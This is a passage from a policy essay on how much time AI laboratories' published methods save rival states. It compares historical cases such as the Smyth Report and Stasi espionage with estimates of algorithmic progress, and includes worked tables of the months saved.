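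Biologists never got the secure channel that officials had promised for sharing the H5N1 details. AI laboratories can more easily share their methods with vetted parties because they already give outside evaluators access to their models. In current negotiations, though, the information a laboratory most wants to protect is sometimes what the evaluator needs to judge or explain a risk, and Reuters reports that this has led to arguments and redactions. If evaluators could say what a laboratory removed, and roughly why, readers would at least know how much to trust the report.

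Whoever vets researchers must also decide whether to admit foreign ones. A safety researcher in Beijing could use a finding to make a Chinese model safer, which would benefit Americans too. Excluding such researchers from every restricted group would make the information more secure but might make Chinese AI less safe.

### When armies use open weights

Military researchers have already used openly released weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from Chinese institutions, including two under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to produce ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this once people had downloaded the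 files.

This is good evidence that state researchers used an American release, but much weaker evidence that the release changed what the Chinese army could do. The researchers described a prototype, and 100,000 records is very little data for a language model. Chinese developers had released their own usable models by the time the work appeared in June 2024, so Llama probably saved little time. Chinese military organisations have since turned to domestic models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms company Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models.

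ChatBIT's makers needed Meta's weights and a modest amount of computing power. If Meta had published only its training method, they would have had to train a whole model first. But they could not have learned from the weights alone how to build a better model. A government should therefore pay more attention to weights if it is worried about what a rival army can do this year, and to methods if it is worried about the next five years.

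### A treaty to restrict the research

Some researchers think secrecy is the wrong remedy because the research itself is too dangerous. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the size of the largest Chinese runs, and restricted research into more efficient training methods.

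The second restriction exists because better methods would gradually undermine the first. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, then after about 35 months a run at the limit would perform as well as a run twenty times as large using the original methods. Progress would probably be slower under a treaty, because developers find and test many of their methods in large training runs. But the limit would still become less effective unless governments lowered it or restricted research.

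A research ban would be harder to check than a compute limit. Inspectors can look for large data centres and count chips, but a few people with a small cluster can test an idea that can be described on one page. Each government would also have to decide which research was dangerous, and a broad ban could stop work on making AI cheaper, safer or easier to understand.

A laboratory that withholds its papers cannot stop others from doing the research, and the treaty would at least address that problem. But China and the United States would each have to believe that the other had stopped, which is harder when laboratories no longer publish. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov took the silence of American physicists as a sign that they were building a bomb. Under the treaty, a government could not tell from a similar silence whether foreign researchers had stopped work or only stopped publishing.

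## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The value of secrecy to an AI laboratory depends partly on how much time publishing its methods would save a rival. In the historical cases, plausible estimates of the time saved range from nothing to a couple of years, and most rest on weak evidence.

| Publication | Who used it | What held the user up | Other routes | Time saved | Evidence |
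|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report, 1945: outline of the American bomb project | Soviet bomb project | Uranium and plutonium | Spies | None, or some months | Strong that specialists read it closely; weak on its effect |
| Zippe's report, 1960: a working centrifuge | Britain; Iraq, by its programme director's account | Engineering skill and parts | Briefings, hiring, theft, own research | Unknown | Good that many states could build one; weak on what the report added |
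| NASA's shuttle documents, to 1982: designs, tests and flight data | Soviet shuttle programme | Heat-shield tiles and other work on the orbiter | KGB collection, photographs | Perhaps a couple of years | Strong on collection; weak on time |
| Ufimtsev's book, 1962: how to calculate radar echoes | Lockheed, for American stealth aircraft | A way to predict faint echoes | A rival American theory, physical models | Months, perhaps more | Good, though partly from memoirs |
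| Japan's computer plan, 1981: goals and general approach | British, European and American governments | Money and coordination | Their own research and plans | None measurable in technology; some funding came sooner | Good on funding |
| Public-key cryptography, 1976–77: full methods | Unknown, because states keep this secret | Little demand for encryption | Independent discovery, as in Britain | Unknown | Very weak |
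| H5N1 papers, 2012: full methods | No known weapons programme | Skilled staff | Techniques that specialists already knew | None known | Only the lack of a known case |
| GPT-3 paper, 2020: design, main settings and results | Chinese and French state-backed projects, among others | Compute and experienced engineers | Own experiments, free software | Weeks from the settings; about six months for Google and DeepMind from knowing the model existed | Good on use; the times are one researcher's judgement |
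| OpenAI's o1 announcement, 2024: results without the method | DeepSeek, a private company | The training method | Earlier papers, own research | Unknown | Good on dates; the rest is mostly DeepSeek's account |
| DeepSeek-R1 paper, 2025: most of the method | ByteDance and Tsinghua University, among others | Details the paper left out | Own experiments | Unknown; one serious reproduction took eight weeks | Strong, with published code and results |

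Publication saved little time when a shortage of materials or hardware was holding up the work. The Soviet bomb project was short of uranium, and most groups that wanted a model like GPT-3 were short of chips. Lockheed's engineers, by contrast, needed a calculation method, which Ufimtsev's book contained.

News that something worked often mattered more than instructions for doing it. GPT-3 and o1 both gave other laboratories a reason to commit people and chips, and Japan's plan persuaded governments to spend money before anything had worked. A company that sells a product can't hide this kind of news for long, even if it guards the method carefully.

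The users nearly always had another way to get the same knowledge. The Soviet bomb and shuttle programmes had spies, while the AI developers mostly had earlier papers and their own experiments. Better security at one laboratory would not have cut off either of those two sources.

The best-documented users of published research are the least like a secret state programme. Companies and universities write papers that cite what they read, and retired aircraft designers write memoirs. A government that successfully copied a foreign method would usually have good reasons not to disclose it.

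### The publications nobody used

Historians write about the Smyth Report because the Soviet Union went on to build a bomb. If a foreign ministry files a technical report and forgets it, historians have nothing to write about. Any list of famous cases therefore makes publication seem more helpful to rivals than it typically is.

Soviet projects used only about a fifth of the documents on Western technology that Soviet collectors acquired. The fraction is probably lower for publications in general, because collectors often looked for things engineers had requested. Most of what Western scientists published never reached the collectors' lists.

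Secrecy biases the list in the other direction. If a weapons laboratory learned something from the H5N1 papers, outsiders may never find out. The list also leaves out papers that governments or companies suppressed, some of which might have been very useful to a rival.

The average can mislead too. If ten papers in a thousand each save a rival six months and the others save it nothing, the average saving is less than two days per paper. Someone who looked only at that average would publish all thousand, and someone who had heard only of the ten might want to restrict the whole field. The right policy depends on whether anyone can recognise the ten in advance.

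A better test starts with a large number of patents, books, papers or stolen documents, whether or not anything came of them. Economists have run such tests in at least four settings. None measured how much sooner one publication helped a state reach a frontier capability, but the results help show which of the patterns above are real.

### When readers gained or lost access

Japan's industrialisation is good evidence that a state can benefit from making foreign technical writing readable. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages (*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, 2025). In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

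Japanese readers had few technical books either, and their language lacked words for much of the new technology. The government produced a technical dictionary and paid for many translations, and 74% of the translators were government employees. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely each industry's technical manuals resembled British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals described spinning machines and steam engines, as the patents did, while charcoal-making manuals had little in common with the patents. Industries like textiles therefore had more to gain from the translations. If an industry scored one standard deviation higher on this measure (a typical gap between an industry and the average), its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster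 and its productivity 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared in Japan only after the books were translated, and it did not appear in poor countries that lacked such books.

Japan's state-funded effort to use published knowledge seems to have worked. But the knowledge was decades old, and Japan could also import machines and hire foreigners who knew how to run them. Juhász and colleagues suggest that access to technical writing was necessary but not sufficient. The study also can't show how much one more book would have helped, and AI researchers in China already read English.

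The First World War affected scientists who were much closer to the frontier. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500 days. Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018) that the share of citations going to recent research from the other side fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to the other side's prewar research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists didn't know about the new work and weren't just refusing to cite an enemy.

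Before 1914, American biochemists relied heavily on leading research from the other side, while American biologists relied more on work done at home. After 1914, the biochemists' paper output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Across all the fields in the study, scientists who depended on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who depended on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost far more output than the others in absolute terms.

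Losing access to a few outstanding papers may therefore hurt a rival's best researchers most. This supports the idea that readers close to the frontier can get the most from a document. But these scientists lost conferences and contacts as well as journals, for years and from a whole group of countries. One company that withholds one paper does much less damage. The biochemists also worked in a country that joined the boycott, so restricting exchange can hurt the side that does it.

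### What twenty years of spying was worth

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) comes closest to measuring what a state gained by copying from a more advanced rival. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of information from its sources in the West. It lists 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989, according to an earlier version of the study (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017). Glitz and Meyersson used each item's keywords to match it to an industry, then checked whether industries that received more information narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany. Productivity here means output from a given amount of labour and equipment.

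Without the Stasi's spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War, according to the final version. The Stasi may have sent more spies to industries that were going to grow anyway. The 2017 version tested for this by using only information from informants who were already in place in 1970, and separately by looking at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave slightly larger effects than the main estimate.

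Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and industries already close to the West German level gained the most. Both findings agree with what happened to scientists after 1914. They also suggest that the documents in the famous cases, though not typical, may resemble the few that matter.

East Germany was still far behind in 1989, after two decades of organised theft. The spying also seems to have displaced some of its own research, so the country may have become better at copying and worse at inventing. Published papers might have been even less useful than stolen documents, because companies don't usually publish their most valuable secrets, but they are easier to use. The study can't show which effect is larger, or how a productivity ratio translates into months saved on a particular machine.

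### What secrecy cost the country that imposed it

During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25. It cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once at the end of November 1945, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years, while one from 1945 was secret for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used these differences to estimate the effects of longer secrecy, comparing each application with other patents from the same year and field.

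The patent secrecy orders seem to have kept information out of print. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and found that words from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the secrecy ended. This is evidence about what the public could read, and foreign spies may have known more. Other wartime secrecy rules were also in force, so the delay can't be attributed to the patent secrecy orders alone.

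The secrecy also slowed American inventors. Among firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Most of the difference came from inventions that other people filed three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. The ideas survived, but a few years' worth of improvements on them seem never to have been made. Some firms, especially small ones, stopped patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960.

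Gross found no such loss of citations for firms with wartime research contracts. This may be partly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with approved partners. If so, controlled disclosure can avoid some of the harm from secrecy, at least for those who are approved.

The study looks at inventors in the United States, so it can't show whether secrecy delayed a foreign state. It also leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents, because most of them stayed secret after 1945. Those patents covered the technology the Soviet Union most wanted to copy.

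### How far the older cases apply to AI

A Soviet engineer who read about making plutonium still needed a reactor. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that an AI researcher with enough chips can use a new method in the next training run. After DeepSeek published R1's method, a student and his colleagues had a small demonstration working within four days. Cryptography is the only older case in the table where readers could try a published method so soon after reading about it.

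AI also needs no rare material, but fewer actors have enough compute than the phrase "anyone with compute" suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example of good methods offsetting weaker hardware, because its models competed with leading American ones after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget. But the training cost DeepSeek published covered only the final run, and analysts cited in the same study put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A government that wanted to do the same would need a large stock of chips.

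Most AI methods also go out of date quickly, although some, such as the transformer, have lasted. Zippe's centrifuge could still help a bomb programme decades later, but a government that wants the best AI needs recent methods.

### How quickly methods improve

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, but this is approximate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

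Other estimates are often close to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year, which means it halves every 4.6 to 12 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at the falling price of running models instead of the cost of training them. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it estimated that methods became about three times as efficient each year. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about four times a year.

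Some estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the compute needed may fall by a factor of ten or more each year, but notes that the estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the treaty on AI research. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute. It finds that the compute needed halves every two months, a result that depends partly on the subjective weights it gives to different levels.

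MIRI's measure is in some ways the right one for a rival trying to catch up. But it may also count gains from distillation, which a paper on training methods wouldn't provide.

Epoch AI also suggests that most of the progress might come from better data. If so, the word "methods" is misleading, and a laboratory could publish its algorithms while keeping the most useful part, its data, to itself.

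Progress may also have been much less steady than a single rate implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training text, which DeepMind's 2022 formula describes. Both advances appeared in open publications. A few items seem to have supplied most of the value, as with the Stasi's documents.

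These gains were also much larger for big training runs than for small ones. The same study puts ten years of progress at about 22,000-fold by the usual estimate, but perhaps only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ operations. A run of that size is tiny by current standards, so the finding matters more for a small university than for a leading Chinese company. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also estimates progress from models that match earlier ones with less compute, had too little data to test whether gains depend on the size of the run.

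### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory finds a method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If other improvements halve that compute every eight months, the method equals eight months of average progress. But suppose rivals would find the method themselves in five months. A rival with half the compute it would need without the method could start training at once if the laboratory published, or five months later if it didn't. Publication would save that rival at most five months, and less if it faced other delays.

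The saving depends heavily on how much compute the rival has. The next table assumes that the rival's stock of chips doesn't grow and it benefits from everyone's other improvements either way.

| Compute the rival has, as a share of what it needs | Start if the laboratory publishes | Start if it does not | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Now | Now | None |
| Two thirds | Now | Month 4.7 | 4.7 months |
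| Half | Now | Month 5 | 5 months |
| One third | Month 4.7 | Month 5 | 0.3 months |
| One quarter | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |

The rival with a quarter of the required compute can't start until the requirement has halved twice. The published method provides one halving, but the rival has to wait eight months for other improvements to provide the second, and by then it would have found the method anyway. The rival with all the required compute can start now with or without the method, though the method reduces the compute its run uses.

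The table covers only one target, the leader's level, and shows that a weak rival might not reach it any sooner with the method. A weak rival could instead use the method to train a more modest model, and a rival with plenty of compute could use it to train a better one. Each would then save up to five months on that model.

The limit depends on the rate of progress. If a rival has half the compute it needs, publication can save it at most the time the compute requirement takes to halve or the time to rediscovery, whichever is shorter.

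| Estimate of progress | Halving time | Most saved if rivals find the method in 5 months | Most saved if they take 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 60 times a year | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Epoch AI's possible 10 times a year | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 4.6 months | 4.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 8 months | 5 months | 8 months |
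| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 12 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small runs | 28 months | 5 months | 24 months |

One more method makes little difference when the whole field is improving quickly, because something equally good will soon replace it. The time to rediscovery matters more when progress is slow. Nobody has measured rediscovery times for a representative set of AI methods, so the five months is an assumption. The 130 days between o1 and R1 are a single, famous case that may not be typical.

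Publishing a larger idea can save rivals more time. A method that cut the compute needed to a tenth would equal about 27 months of progress at the eight-month rate. If rivals would otherwise take two years to find it, publication could save some of them the full two years. A method that halves compute is therefore a poor guide to the effect of publishing an advance as large as the transformer.

The bottom row also needs a caveat, because if the gains from better methods depend on scale, a rival whose compute isn't growing gets less from everyone else's improvements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly argues that past progress would have looked much less impressive if training runs had stayed the same size. Such a rival would have to wait longer without the published method, but the method might also save it less than half its compute.

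A rival that can buy chips can also catch up by using more of them. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months. If the compute needed for a given level of performance also halves every eight months, such a rival could close a twofold gap in about three months, so publication would save it that long at most. A published method is more valuable to a country that can't get more chips, as long as it already has nearly enough.

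If a laboratory's rivals would have found each of its methods five months later anyway, publishing everything puts them about five months ahead of where they would have been, however many papers there are. The time saved can add up when each discovery builds on the one before, because a rival that finds the first method late also starts looking for the second one late.

AI may change these numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that AI will automate much of this research relatively early, which could make methods improve faster. Two laboratories with equally good AI systems doing their research might then rediscover each other's methods within weeks. A country without such systems could take much longer, and would gain more from reading published papers.
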